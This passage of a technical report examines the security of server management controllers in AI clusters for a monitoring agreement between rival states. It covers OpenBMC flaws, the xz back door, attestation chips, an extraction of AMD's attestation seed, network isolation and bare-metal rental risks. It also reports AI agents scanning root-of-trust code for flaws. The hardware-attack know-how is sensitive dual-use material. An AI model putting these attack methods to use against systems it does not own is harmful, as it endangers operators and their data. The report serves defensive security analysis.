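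| No closed add-ons | The GPUs, network chips and security chips run closed firmware | Fails for the tray; unclear for the BMC image alone |
| A trustworthy chip and start-up code | Both the BMC chip and the security chip that protects it have start-up code the owner can't replace | The owner has to assume it |

The tray therefore runs open code but gives its owner little control. NVIDIA might offer its largest customers more control privately. Manufacturers that build their own version of the tray can also supply different host BMC firmware, so a cloud company working with one of them might be able to hold that controller's key.

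Even this would leave most of the controllers with their existing suppliers. In the 10,000-GPU cluster counted earlier, host BMCs make up 2,502 of the 9,869 controllers, about a quarter. NVIDIA would still sign the firmware for the HMCs, which manage the GPUs, and for the switch BMCs.

Even on such a server, open code lets the owner search for flaws without reverse-engineering a compiled image. The owner can also see which commands the BMC is supposed to accept, then test whether it accepts any others.

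### OpenBMC's security record

The worst publicly known flaw in OpenBMC before 2026 was CVE-2021-39296. In version 2.9, specially constructed IPMI messages let an attacker bypass the login and take full control, according to Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296*. The vulnerability database Intruder lists its severity score as 10, the maximum. Google's security researchers discovered the flaw, and Moore counts five code changes that fixed it. He groups it with flaws in which the BMC lets a message's sender influence which security checks the BMC applies.

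OpenBMC's IPMI software also has the login-bypass and privilege flaws that Moore's company disclosed on 15 September 2026. Moore had already indicated the type of error in his August slides.

In an IPMI login, the two sides first agree on which algorithms to use. The user then gives a name and proves knowledge of the password, and the BMC opens a session only after that. The BMC must track how far each login has got and reject any message that doesn't belong at that point. It must also make sure that the name, password and privileges it is using all belong to the same login.

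Moore lists two OpenBMC flaws that break these rules. An open session can be reassigned, and the BMC can check the proof of the password against a leftover default value instead of the user's real password. The cryptography can be sound in both cases, because the mistake is in when the BMC makes a check or which data it uses. Such errors are hard to spot by reading one function at a time, since each function may look correct. Moore cites CVE-2026-16140 and CVE-2026-16141 for sessions that can be reassigned, but doesn't say which product they concern.

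#### How one flaw spreads

A flaw in the shared code can affect every maker that uses it. Moore found login flaws in OpenBMC-based products from both NVIDIA, an American company, and H3C, a Chinese one. Another example is CVE-2024-41660, a memory error in a small program that helps other devices on the network find the BMC. Eclypsium notes that OpenBMC included this program by default, so a maker could ship the flaw without choosing to offer the feature.

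The fix has to reach servers by the same route, and some makers are slow to update the components they use. Eclypsium compared the age of two important components in several products: the Linux kernel and OpenSSL, which encrypts web connections.

| Firmware | Firmware released | Kernel version from | OpenSSL version from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel S2600WF | January 2024 | July 2017 | September 2023 |
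| Dell R670csp | December 2024 | December 2022 | January 2024 |
| Supermicro X14DBG-AP | December 2024 | October 2021 | April 2020 |
| AMI OneTree 2.0 | January 2025 | August 2024 | October 2024 |

The Supermicro firmware contained a version of OpenSSL that was more than four years old and out of support. An old version number doesn't prove that a product is vulnerable, because makers often add individual fixes to old versions. Eclypsium's counts of known flaws are also a poor guide to risk. It counted up to 2,920 in Supermicro's kernel and up to 1,961 in Intel's, even though Intel's kernel is four years older.

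It can be difficult to tell which makers have a given flaw. IBM disclosed three in its OpenBMC firmware in 2026:

- IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* describes a flaw that let users with read-only accounts make themselves administrators.
- Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) records one in the update process, through which an administrator could run arbitrary code under certain conditions.
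- MITRE's *Open BMC Denial of Service* (2026) covers one that could stop the service from working.

All three records name only IBM's products. If a flaw is in code IBM added, only IBM has to fix it, but if it is in the shared code, dozens of products may need a fix. Because the code is open, an outsider can look for the same lines in the shared project, but confirming that another maker's finished product contains them takes more work.

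### Is open firmware safer?

Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone checks it carefully. The code behind CVE-2021-39296 had been public for years when Google's researchers reported the flaw, and several of the world's largest technology companies were using the project. Five years later, Moore's team found more critical errors in the same login procedure. Some may have been there in 2021, in which case the people who fixed the first flaw missed them.

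Closed firmware did no better, though. Moore found the same missing integrity check in IPMI software that three vendors had written separately. Supermicro's BMCs could also accept a login step out of order, and HPE's could accept a mislabelled choice of login algorithm. Moore notes that the OpenBMC flaw was the only one of this protocol-level kind that researchers published between 2013 and his own work. Open code may therefore have let researchers find in 2021 the type of error that stayed hidden in closed products until 2026. This counts only slightly in favour of openness, because it is one case and Google had its own reasons to examine OpenBMC.

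Attackers can read the code too. When the project publishes a fix, they can see where the flaw was and target products whose makers haven't yet released the fix. Closed firmware has the same problem to a lesser degree, since attackers have to compare compiled images to find the change.

A deliberate back door is a harder test of open-source review than an accidental flaw. In 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found one in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years making useful contributions and become a maintainer of the project. The attacker hid the malicious code in test files and activated it with a script included in the release packages but missing from the public code repository. Freund noticed it because remote logins had become about half a second slower.

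An outsider found the back door within weeks and could prove what it did, which supports the argument for open code, although the discovery was largely luck. The case also shows why reproducible builds are useful. If distributors had built the program only from the public repository, the script that activated the attack would have been missing.

For two rival states, the strongest argument for open firmware is that neither needs the maker's permission to inspect it. They can read the same code, run the same tests and dispute each other's findings in public. If both check the build, the maker can't show one a clean copy and the other a different one. A state may still struggle to get its own fixes accepted. In October 2024, the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian maintainers because of sanctions. Russia can still read and copy the kernel, but those developers lost their official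 role in deciding what goes into it.

For these reasons, open firmware is probably better than closed firmware for an agreement, but the parties should expect it to contain serious flaws. They would have to pay for regular reviews, because existing users evidently haven't reviewed it enough.

### Smaller and alternative designs

Another approach is to build a controller that can do less. A full OpenBMC system contains a Linux kernel, a web server and two management protocols, all of which can have flaws. Oxide, an American company that sells complete racks for private clouds, has removed most of these components. Its servers replace the conventional BMC with a simple microcontroller called a service processor, which has about 1 MB of working memory, far less than a Linux-based BMC needs. It runs Hubris, a small open-source operating system that Oxide wrote. Oxide fixes the set of programs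 when it builds the image, and hardware protection keeps each program out of the others' memory.

The service processor turns the server on and off, controls its fans and provides a text console. It doesn't offer IPMI, Redfish, a graphical console or virtual USB disks. It also has no PCI Express connection, so it can't read host memory by DMA as iLO 4 could. This is a stronger guarantee than a software setting, because a firmware update can't add the connection.

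Oxide's service processor can still write the image the host starts from, and it manages the voltage regulators, so a malicious version could replace the host's start-up code or shut the server down. Oxide also signs its own releases, so customers still rely on the company even though the code is public. Oxide designed its racks for general computing on ordinary processors. An AI rack would need a similar redesign of its GPU boards, network cards and switches, and only NVIDIA could do most of that work.

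The u-bmc project tried to simplify the software while keeping the usual hardware. It uses a minimal Linux system with most of its programs written in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors, and it replaces IPMI with more modern protocols. An owner could in principle install it on a server with an unlocked ASPEED chip, but u-bmc supports few boards and has remained largely experimental. It also leaves the chip's connections to the host in place, so an attacker who took over the BMC could still use them.

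Huawei's openUBMC is a full-featured BMC system that Huawei has opened to other companies, so it doesn't reduce what the controller can do. But it does make Huawei's firmware much easier to study. Moore, who could not decrypt the company's older iBMC images, ran openUBMC in an emulator.

The undocumented administrator key described earlier was in openUBMC. Open-sourcing the project had not led Huawei or its partners to remove the key, though it probably made the key easier for an outsider to find. A foreign inspector could also search the public code for similar keys. On Huawei's own servers, the inspector would still need to know whether the installed image matched that code, who could sign a replacement, and what the underlying HiSilicon chip was doing.

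## Can another chip show what firmware the controller runs?

An inspector who has read an image's source code still has to find out whether a particular BMC is running that image. The version number the BMC displays isn't proof, because a compromised controller can display any number, as iLOBleed did. A separate chip, called a platform root of trust, could provide better evidence by checking the BMC's firmware before the BMC starts.

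### Protection, detection and recovery

The usual description of the chip's job comes from NIST, the US standards institute. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) calls for protecting a server's firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that happen anyway, and recovering from them quickly. Regenscheid's 2017 draft lists the BMC among the devices that need these defences.

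Frazelle's *Securing the Boot Process* describes how Google's Titan chip checks host firmware. When the power comes on, Titan holds the machine in reset, a state in which its processors run no instructions. Titan starts from code built into the chip, tests its own memory and checks the signature on its own firmware. It then checks the host firmware in the flash chip before letting the machine start. A platform root of trust can check the firmware in the BMC's flash in the same way.

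The root of trust continues to protect the BMC's flash while the BMC is running. OpenPRoT, an open-source project that writes firmware for root-of-trust chips, describes two ways to connect one. In the first, the root of trust sits on the wires between the BMC and its flash. It lets the BMC read freely but passes on only the writes that a policy allows. This limits how fast the flash can run, so OpenPRoT prefers the second, which uses two flash chips and a switch. The root of trust selects which flash chip the BMC can access directly, and protection against writes appears to depend on the flash chip's own locking features.

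Both arrangements hold two copies of the firmware, which makes recovery possible. The root of trust can write an update over the unused copy, switch to it, and switch back if the new version fails its check. An implant in the BMC couldn't fake this kind of update, because the BMC doesn't carry it out. But as of version 0.5, OpenPRoT had not yet written the recovery chapters of its specification.

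Settings are harder to defend than code. A BMC has to save passwords, network addresses and logs, so the chip can't lock the whole flash. Regenscheid's draft warns that an attacker may use the normal interfaces to make correctly formatted but harmful changes. Moore's doctored configuration backup is an example.

### Attestation, step by step

A platform root of trust protects the server's owner, but a verifier elsewhere also needs evidence that the check took place. Attestation provides it in five steps:

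1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. For the BlueField card, NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* specifies 32 bytes. A recording of an earlier answer won't contain the new number, so the operator can't replay one.
2. **Measurement.** The chip retrieves the digest of the BMC firmware that it computed at start-up.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs the measurement and the random number together, using a secret key that is supposed to stay inside the chip.
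4. **Certificate chain.** The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key. A certificate says that this key belongs to a genuine chip, a second certificate vouches for the signer of the first, and so on up to a root certificate that the verifier already trusts. The root usually belongs to the chip's maker.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier looks up the measurement in a list of digests of approved firmware, called reference values. If the digest isn't there, the BMC loaded something the verifier hasn't approved.

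SPDM, the protocol that components use to prove their identity to each other, standardises the messages for most of this. DMTF published version 1.4.0 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* in 2025. SPDM has since become an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706 (2026), which two states might find easier to cite in an agreement than an industry document. Products lag behind the specification. NVIDIA's guide to attesting its devices (2025) describes SPDM 1.1, while OpenPRoT requires at least 1.2, so two products that both support SPDM may need adjustment before they can communicate.

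The Open Compute Project's *OCP Security announces version 1.0 specs for root of trust* describes a server in which each network card or drive has a root of trust that checks that component's firmware. The platform root of trust checks the BMC and host firmware, then collects signed measurements from all the components. The server's owner decides whose signatures to accept. The server typically uses a TPM, a standard security chip on the motherboard, to report to the outside.

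The evidence may pass through the BMC on its way out, and OpenBMC has a design for publishing SPDM identities and measurements over Redfish. A compromised BMC could withhold the evidence, but it couldn't alter it without invalidating the signature.

An attacker could also target the verifier's own software. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that this software has to read data from machines that may be hostile, with separate code for each type of device. In existing systems, a bug in the code for one device can let an attacker falsify the results for all of them. The paper's design isolates each piece of checking code from the rest, which would suit an AI cluster with chips from several makers.

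Sadri Sinaki and colleagues also distinguish the party that vouches for the device from the party that supplies the reference values. In an NVIDIA rack, NVIDIA can be both, and it signs the firmware as well. An operator who trusts NVIDIA still gains a good defence against everyone else, but a verifier who doesn't trust it learns only that the rack matches NVIDIA's own reference values.

### The main designs and who controls them

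| Design | What it is | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerberus | A separate chip that guards the firmware of the BMC, host and other components | Microsoft, in its own Azure servers |
| Caliptra | An open-source block inside a larger chip, such as the AST2700 | The company that makes the larger chip, with an optional second signature from the owner |
| OpenTitan | An open-source design for a separate security chip | The chip's maker signs the first changeable program, and the owner signs the rest |
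| OpenPRoT | Open-source firmware for a platform root of trust | Whoever builds and signs it for a particular chip |
| NVIDIA's external root of trust | Separate security chips on its boards, six in a GB200 compute tray | NVIDIA, which keeps the firmware closed |

Cerberus is the clearest example of a company checking its own servers. According to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*, each chip has an identity certificate that traces back to a Microsoft certificate authority. A manifest lists the permitted firmware versions, and an Azure service compares each server's measurements with the approved values before letting that server run customers' work. Microsoft runs the servers, issues the identities and chooses the approved versions, so it doesn't have to prove the result to anyone else.

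Hydra, the BMC that Microsoft developed with Nuvoton, has a built-in root of trust that can block the BMC's access to a debugging interface until the BMC has attested to its firmware. Attestation then limits what the BMC can do to the host, in addition to showing the owner what firmware it runs.

Unlike the other designs, Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced together in 2022, is part of the chip it reports on. In an AST2700, this removes the exposed wires between the BMC and its checker, but it also means that ASPEED supplies both.

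OpenTitan divides signing authority between the chip's maker and its owner, which makes it the most useful model for parties that don't trust each other. The chip's permanent code accepts a first program signed by the maker, and that program accepts firmware signed by the current owner. The owner can transfer the chip to a new owner. The maker still signs the program that enforces these rules, so the owner is not fully independent of the maker.

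### What a valid answer establishes

If the chip is sound, a valid answer shows that a particular image was in the BMC's flash when the BMC last started. This lets a verifier that can't visit the data centre rule out most implants that replace the firmware, including ones that fake a version number.

Like a valid signature, attestation doesn't show that the image is harmless. As Frazelle points out about attestation in general, the verifier still has to judge whether to trust the software, so malicious code in an official release will pass unless a review has found it.

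The answer is also weak evidence of what the BMC has run since start-up. A BMC may run for months without restarting, so a new signature can cover a measurement that is months old. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running firmware and keeps their code in memory, neither the flash image nor the measurement changes. An agreement could require operators to restart BMCs at unpredictable times, which usually doesn't interrupt the host. That would clear code held only in memory, but an attacker might get back in through the same flaw or leave a harmful setting that the BMC loads again.

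A measurement also covers only the parts of the firmware that someone chose to include, much as Supermicro's root of trust left out the kernel on one board. So the verifier needs an exact list of what each digest covers.

Physical access creates further problems. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) covers devices that an attacker attaches to the wires between a TPM and the chip whose firmware the TPM records. That chip may be a BMC. Microsoft has warned that such an attacker could falsify the measurements on their way to the TPM. An operator might also pass the verifier's challenge to an unmodified server in another room and return that server's answer. The certificate identifies the security chip, but not the board it's soldered to. Inspectors would have to record which chip belongs to which server and seal the boards.

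### AI agents find flaws in open roots of trust

A root of trust is a small computer with its own firmware, and it can have the same kinds of flaws as a BMC. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (*MJOLNIR*, November 2026) reported on AI agents that searched for such flaws. The agents read each project's code along with a short description of what it has to defend against. One agent looked for flaws in each file, another tried to refute the findings, and a third wrote tests to reproduce those that survived. Project maintainers then judged the results.

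| Code examined | New flaws confirmed |
| --- | --- |
| Caliptra, main firmware | 37 |
| Caliptra, firmware for its companion controller | 9 |
| Caliptra, code that derives identities for other components | 0 |
| OpenTitan, first changeable start-up program | 3 |
| OpenTitan, top level of the chip's hardware design | 5 |
| OpenPRoT, main services | 10 |
| **Total** | **64** |

The total overstates the number of separate flaws because 37 of the findings come from nine scans with three AI models, and MacDonald and colleagues counted a flaw again whenever another scan found it. One model's 24 findings, for example, pointed to 16 places in the code. The other 27 findings in the total come from single scans.

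The findings also vary in seriousness. Some are missing safeguards against physical attacks, which an attacker could exploit only with further equipment or another flaw. The reviewers disagreed about whether to count roughly half of the 56 Caliptra findings that more than one person judged, largely because one reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could use the flaw on its own. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding details of the flaws until the projects fix them, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any of the flaws would allow a false attestation.

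An earlier flaw in Caliptra's firmware made it accept certain commands without checking whether the sender had the right to give them. This could have let ordinary software on the chip read or write memory by DMA. The project has fixed the flaw.

The search also missed many flaws. MacDonald and colleagues tested their system on an older Caliptra release with 34 flaws that the project had since fixed. The agents found 17 of them with Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. Repeating a scan helped. Five Flash scans of the main firmware found 25 issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. A clean result from one scan is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound.

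On balance, the study strengthens the case for open designs. A scan of Caliptra's main firmware cost about $31 with the stronger Gemini model and $180 with the weaker one, which read far more text. Two rival states could each run hundreds of scans with models they chose themselves. Three root-of-trust projects already use the system to check proposed changes, and it examined more than 800 in four months. Outsiders can't scan the source code of NVIDIA's security chips, because NVIDIA hasn't published it.

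### The extraction of AMD's attestation seed

Anyone who obtains the secret behind a chip's signatures can forge its attestation reports, however carefully the chip checks firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained this secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The work concerns the host's processor rather than a BMC, but it tests whether a machine running old firmware can pass for an updated one, which every attestation scheme is meant to prevent.

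Milan contains a small security processor that signs reports for customers who rent protected virtual machines. AMD made the signing key depend on the firmware version so that an attacker who breaks into old firmware can't forge reports about new firmware. Each processor has its own secret seed, stored in fuses. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255, and permanent code in the chip hashes the seed a number of times equal to 255 minus the version number. Version 4 therefore receives the result of 251 rounds, and version 3 receives the result of 252. Version 4 can compute version 3's value by hashing once more, but an attacker who takes over version 3 can't compute version 4's value, because nobody can run the hash backwards. AMD repeats the process for later layers of firmware.

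All of this depends on the seed staying secret. Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the security processor through a firmware-loading flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. They then found that the chip blocked later programs from reading the seed but still let them write to the fuses that held it, and they used this to recover the seed. With the seed, they could compute the signing key for any version, including ones AMD hasn't released.

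An affected processor's report of its firmware version proves very little. The server can run firmware with known flaws while reporting the latest version, and the report's signature will still verify against AMD's genuine certificates. Each processor has a different seed, so an attacker has to repeat the extraction on every machine. That protects other people's servers, but an operator that wanted to deceive a verifier would have access to all its own machines.

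The attack needs only software. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite the server's firmware flash. Shen and Qin rewrote it through the board's BMC.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says the first step isn't possible from firmware version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. Shen and Qin reply that an attacker can reinstall the older firmware, because Milan doesn't reject old versions of the program concerned. AMD's bulletin doesn't mention the seed extraction. AMD told the researchers that an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw that was already public. That reasoning is unconvincing, because the versioned keys were supposed to limit the damage from that kind of old flaw.

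The first step fails on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, which also check the firmware after decrypting it. The results change less for a monitoring agreement than for cloud customers. Shen and Qin note that other researchers had already extracted these secrets in 2021 by disturbing the processor's voltage, which requires physical access. AMD's security model excludes physical attacks, but the operator in an agreement has physical access because the servers are in its own building.

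Some other designs derive the signing key partly from a digest of the firmware, so altered firmware gets a different key. Caliptra does this, following the DICE standard. This is a better defence against altered code, but it doesn't help if someone extracts the device's root secret. The digests of approved firmware are usually public, so the attacker could combine one with the secret and compute the approved firmware's key.

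### What two rival states would need

If two states wanted to rely on the same chip to show what firmware BMCs are running, they would first need reference values that both trust. They could compute these from reproducible builds of open firmware or, with more difficulty, from closed firmware that the maker lets both of them inspect.

They would also have to review the code of both the BMC and the root of trust. The root of trust's code is much smaller, but an error in it undermines every result. The MJOLNIR study suggests that they should expect to find flaws and plan for them, with a deadline for installing updates and a rule for retiring chips that no update can fix. Without such a rule, an operator could keep using a chip like Milan, whose responses look valid but prove little.

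Custody of the keys is probably the hardest part, because several keys matter:

| Key | What its holder could do |
| --- | --- |
| Certificate authority for chip identities | Certify a fake chip that signs any measurement |
| Signing key for the root of trust's own firmware | Install a version that reports false measurements |
| Key for the list of approved BMC images | Approve a malicious image |

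The states could reduce their dependence on the certificate authority by reading the public key from each chip at a joint inspection. OpenPRoT requires SPDM commands that let a chip request a new certificate and store it, so each state could also issue its own certificates. For the 10,000-GPU cluster described earlier, they would have to enrol chips for 2,502 host BMCs, which would be tedious but feasible. They would still have to trust that the factory hadn't kept copies of the secret keys.

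The two-signature rule suggested earlier for BMC firmware would also work for the other two keys. Frazelle describes a further safeguard proposed by Mullvad, a Swedish privacy company: a public log that lets owners add entries but lets nobody remove them. If servers accept only images in the log, nobody can quietly give one customer a special version. The log wouldn't expose malicious code in an image that everyone receives.

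In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes linking attestations from individual components with tamper-evident cameras and records of who enters the building. That would make it harder to swap chips or attach devices to the wires. Aarne also argues that much of the technology exists as separate pieces but lacks precise standards, and that states can't make agreements about it until standards define what they are agreeing to.

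OpenPRoT aims to standardise a connector for the root of trust on the removable BMC cards described earlier. In principle, each state could then supply its own chip, and neither would have to trust the other's. But a chip that can hold a BMC in reset can also stop a server from being managed or started. An operator would have good reason to refuse a foreign chip with that power, and might accept one only if all it can do is read the flash and sign what it reads.

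## Can the controller be cut off from the network and the host?

An operator that can't fully check a BMC's firmware can still limit what the BMC can reach. This takes two barriers. A network barrier controls who can send commands to the BMC and where the BMC can send data. A host barrier limits what the BMC and the server can do to each other across the motherboard.

### The network barrier

The main official advice comes from a guide that the NSA and CISA published in June 2023. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, the agencies advise administrators to put BMCs on their own virtual network (VLAN), limit which computers can communicate with them, and restrict or block their internet access. If a BMC must download updates from the internet, the firewall should allow only that traffic, and only during the download. The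 agencies also recommend protecting unused BMCs the same way, because someone may plug one in by accident.

The day before, CISA had given US civilian agencies 14 days from discovery to take an exposed management interface off the public internet or put strict access controls in front of it. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Mitigating the Risk from Internet-Exposed Management Interfaces* (2023) names HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC as examples of these interfaces.

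Newer guidance covers AI systems but is less specific about BMCs. In May 2026, NIST (2026) published the final version of its security advice for supercomputers, including those that train AI models. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), divides such a system into four zones and admits only system administrators to the management zone. It recommends that they enter through an approved gateway, on a network or VLAN that ordinary users don't share. The draft never mentions BMCs, so an operator has to work out that they belong in this zone.

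#### How separate is the network?

A VLAN is a weaker barrier than separate cables and switches. A VLAN labels each packet so that management traffic and ordinary traffic can share equipment without mixing. The NSA's *Performing Out of Band Network Management* (2020) warns that management traffic may accidentally leak onto the ordinary network, or that devices there may capture it, and recommends encrypting it. The NSA also says that designers often forget to isolate supporting services, such as the server that checks administrators' logins. An attacker who takes over that server could enter the management network with a valid account.

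A compromised BMC can also be used to attack others on the same management network. Moore recommends a separate VLAN for each device where the layout allows it, because an attacker anywhere on the same segment can exploit some flaws without logging in. A large cluster can run out of VLAN numbers, however. The standard allows 4,094 usable numbers, and the 10,000-GPU cluster counted earlier has 7,367 controllers even without the HMCs, which administrators reach through the host BMCs. The operator could reuse numbers on unconnected switches, or use a switch setting that lets each controller exchange traffic only with the gateway.

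The BMC should also have its own network port, but setting it to use that port doesn't remove its side link to the host's network card. Moore found that switching a BMC to the shared port takes administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco servers, but only the lower Operator level on Huawei's. Malicious firmware could switch ports without those rights, so anyone who distrusts the firmware needs a network card that doesn't support the side link. Filtering the BMC's hardware address on the ordinary network switches would help less, because the BMC might be able to copy the host's address.

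#### Traffic in and out

Blocking every route from the management network to the internet cuts off the maker's cloud service. It also stops a BMC from sending data to an outside computer, unless it has another path, such as the shared port.

An isolated controller still needs the maker's signed updates. If an administrator downloads an image and transfers it to the controller, any malicious code in the image goes with it, and that code may not need further instructions. For example, it could switch the server off on a date written into the firmware.

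Sensor data may have to leave the management network, perhaps for a monitoring centre or a verifier. A one-way link, or data diode, can carry it without opening a route back. The diode is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software setting can reverse it. Redfish needs requests as well as replies, so a computer on the management network would collect the readings and send copies through the diode.

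A data diode blocks outsiders' commands, but a BMC could still hide stolen data in the readings it sends. The collecting computer can reduce this risk by passing on only a fixed set of rounded numbers at fixed intervals, though the readings could still be false.

#### What operators do in practice

Some AI companies evidently lack even a basic network barrier. In the July 2026 survey by researchers at Lava, 24,650 exposed controllers disclosed data that an attacker could use to guess a password. BTW Media reports that the researchers recovered factory-format passwords for two recent Supermicro systems at an unnamed GPU provider. They did not log in and say the provider later fixed the exposure.

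Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, has a stricter arrangement. Chamorro and Weekly explain in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that each management network is accessible only within its own data centre. Staff must go through gateway computers and the company's own access-control service. Cloudflare disables the default BMC accounts and logs every login, restart and firmware change.

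Cloudflare also reports that a supplier told it about serious flaws in some of its Quanta servers. The flaws belonged to the Pantsdown family, so a separate management network could not protect against them. Cloudflare found that some of its firmware versions were vulnerable and installed a patch from Quanta. It found no malicious activity in its logs.

Supermicro likewise says an isolated private network would "reduce, but not eliminate" the exposure from flaws that Eclypsium found in Supermicro's virtual boot media.

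### The host barrier

#### Commands from the host

The first of Moore's six precautions is to turn off IPMI and use only Redfish in its place. That removes most of the known weaknesses, but Moore also lists five flaws in Redfish and web interfaces, one of which gives an attacker full control without a login. The second precaution is to disable the in-band command channel, which he ranks ahead of separate VLANs and dedicated ports because the channel needs no BMC login.

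Disabling the in-band channel protects the BMC from the host. It does nothing to protect the host from the BMC.

Moore suggests disabling the channel by blocking the relevant drivers in the host's operating system. This works against ordinary programs, but somebody with root access can load the drivers again, so a setting in the BMC is stronger if the host can't change it. Moore's slides also show an internal network link between the host and the BMC that doesn't pass through any switch. The operator has to close that link and the Pantsdown bridges as well.

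Cloudflare needs the host-to-BMC channel for firmware updates and monitoring, so it keeps the channel but limits which applications can use it. This is reasonable for a company that controls all the software on its hosts, but it would be riskier for one that gives customers root access.

#### Memory access and flash

The IOMMU can stop the BMC from reading the host's memory by DMA. This is harder in AI servers because GPUs and network cards exchange data directly for speed, and the IOMMU can slow this down. NVIDIA's documentation for NCCL, the library its GPUs use to communicate, warns that the IOMMU can greatly reduce performance or even cause a hang. AMD advises customers with its AI accelerators to run the IOMMU in "pass-through" mode, which gives devices used by the host itself unrestricted access to memory. An operator may therefore have an IOMMU that is switched on but doesn't block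 the BMC. The operator would need to restrict the BMC separately and test that this works.

Write protection can keep the BMC from replacing the host's start-up code. An electrical lock on the flash chip is best, since BMC software can't release a lock it has no connection to. But the lock can't cover the host's firmware settings, which NVIDIA's team changed to disable secure boot. A password on the firmware's setup menu blocks such changes when they're made through the remote console, but not when they're written directly to the flash chip.

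Even with these protections in place, the BMC can still cut the host's power and report whatever temperature or power draw it likes.

### Encrypted memory

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that protect a program's data from the owner of the machine it runs on. AMD's version for virtual machines is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. A BMC that copied this memory by DMA would get only encrypted data, so this protects the data better than an IOMMU setting that the BMC might change.

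In their designs for protected virtual machines, AMD and Intel both treat host firmware, the hypervisor and outside devices as untrusted. NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with the H100, which encrypts traffic between itself and the protected virtual machine and blocks other access to the GPU memory that virtual machine uses. The BMC is outside the trusted boundary in all three designs, so in principle a malicious BMC shouldn't be able to read the model. However, none of them guarantees that the server will keep running, and a BMC can still switch it off.

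A component outside the trusted boundary can still affect what happens inside it. The voltage attack in *PMFault* worked against SGX, Intel's older form of confidential computing. Intel had responded to earlier voltage attacks by disabling the processor's own voltage control and letting remote parties check that it was off. Chen and Oswald bypassed this fix by using the BMC. Intel told them that its own server boards weren't vulnerable but did not comment on what the attack meant for SGX.

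Memory modules may offer another route. In *BadRAM* (2024), De Meulemeester, Wilke, Oswald and colleagues altered the small chip that reports a memory module's size to the processor. The chip then reported more memory than the module had, so two addresses could refer to the same location. This let the researchers defeat SEV-SNP, including its attestation. They needed brief physical access for most modules, but some manufacturers leave the chip unlocked, so software can change it. AMD has since released firmware that checks for the attack at start-up.

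BMCs are often connected to the chips that store a memory module's identity data. Moore found that iLO 4 and iLO 5 register, at the User privilege level, a command for permanently changing this data. Nobody has publicly shown a BMC carrying out the BadRAM attack, and AMD's fix should stop it on updated servers. But BadRAM and Moore's finding together suggest that a security review of confidential computing should include the board's management buses.

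Confidential computing would probably protect model weights from an ordinary BMC implant. That protection is less certain against an operator who also has physical access, and confidential computing doesn't verify the sensor readings the BMC reports.

### Rented servers

Some cloud companies rent out whole physical servers, known as bare-metal servers. AI developers often choose them because no virtualisation software uses any of the machine's capacity. The customer gets root access to the host, which may let them change the BMC in ways that last after the rental ends.

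Eclypsium demonstrated this in February 2019 with a finding it called Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server with a Supermicro board from IBM's SoftLayer service, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC firmware, and added a BMC user account. They returned the server and rented machines until they got the same one back. IBM had removed the extra account, but the altered firmware was still running. The BMC's old logs and root password had also survived.

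An attacker could have left an implant instead of a harmless bit, and used it to spy on later customers or disable their servers. IBM said that between customers it would reflash every BMC with factory firmware, erase the logs and change the passwords. It rated the problem as low severity, which Eclypsium disputed.

Reflashing the controller is sensible, but an implant like iLOBleed could fake the reflash, so the provider also needs a separate security chip or some other way to check the result.

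A flaw in the provider's own management software can also give customers access to BMCs. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed one in Ironic, open-source software that cloud operators use to prepare physical servers for customers. Ironic logs in to each server's BMC to restart the server and install an operating system. It also has a function that sends the BMC any IPMI command a user specifies. One way of calling this function was restricted to system administrators, but anyone allowed to deploy a server could call it as a deployment step. Anyone allowed to start custom cleaning or servicing jobs could also call it.

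Neither barrier would have stopped these commands, which came from a computer that is supposed to be on the management network and used a BMC login that has administrator rights by default. They did not use the host's in-band channel. OpenStack's patch blocks the function in these procedures, and OpenStack warned cloud operators who rely on the function to check that their own procedures still work.

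The advisory reports no attacks, but it shows that the gateway to an isolated network needs as much protection as the BMCs behind it, because the gateway's software can control all of them.

Customers have the opposite worry, since the provider controls the BMC during the rental. A company training a model on rented servers can secure its own operating system, but it can't put the BMC on a different network or check who logs in to it. It has to trust the provider, or use confidential computing and accept the gaps described above. In its 2025 draft, NIST asks operators to clear a user's data from GPUs before assigning them to someone else, but gives no corresponding instruction for management controllers.

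### The operational price

Hardware in large AI clusters fails often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate per GPU, a 10,000-GPU cluster would have about five interruptions a day. Only three of Meta's interruptions required significant manual intervention, and automated systems handled the rest.

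Many of these failures need only a software restart from the host. But a frozen host needs its power turned off and on again, which the BMC normally does. Operators can still use BMCs on an isolated network, because the on-call engineer can log in through the gateway. This requires some extra equipment and makes login slower.

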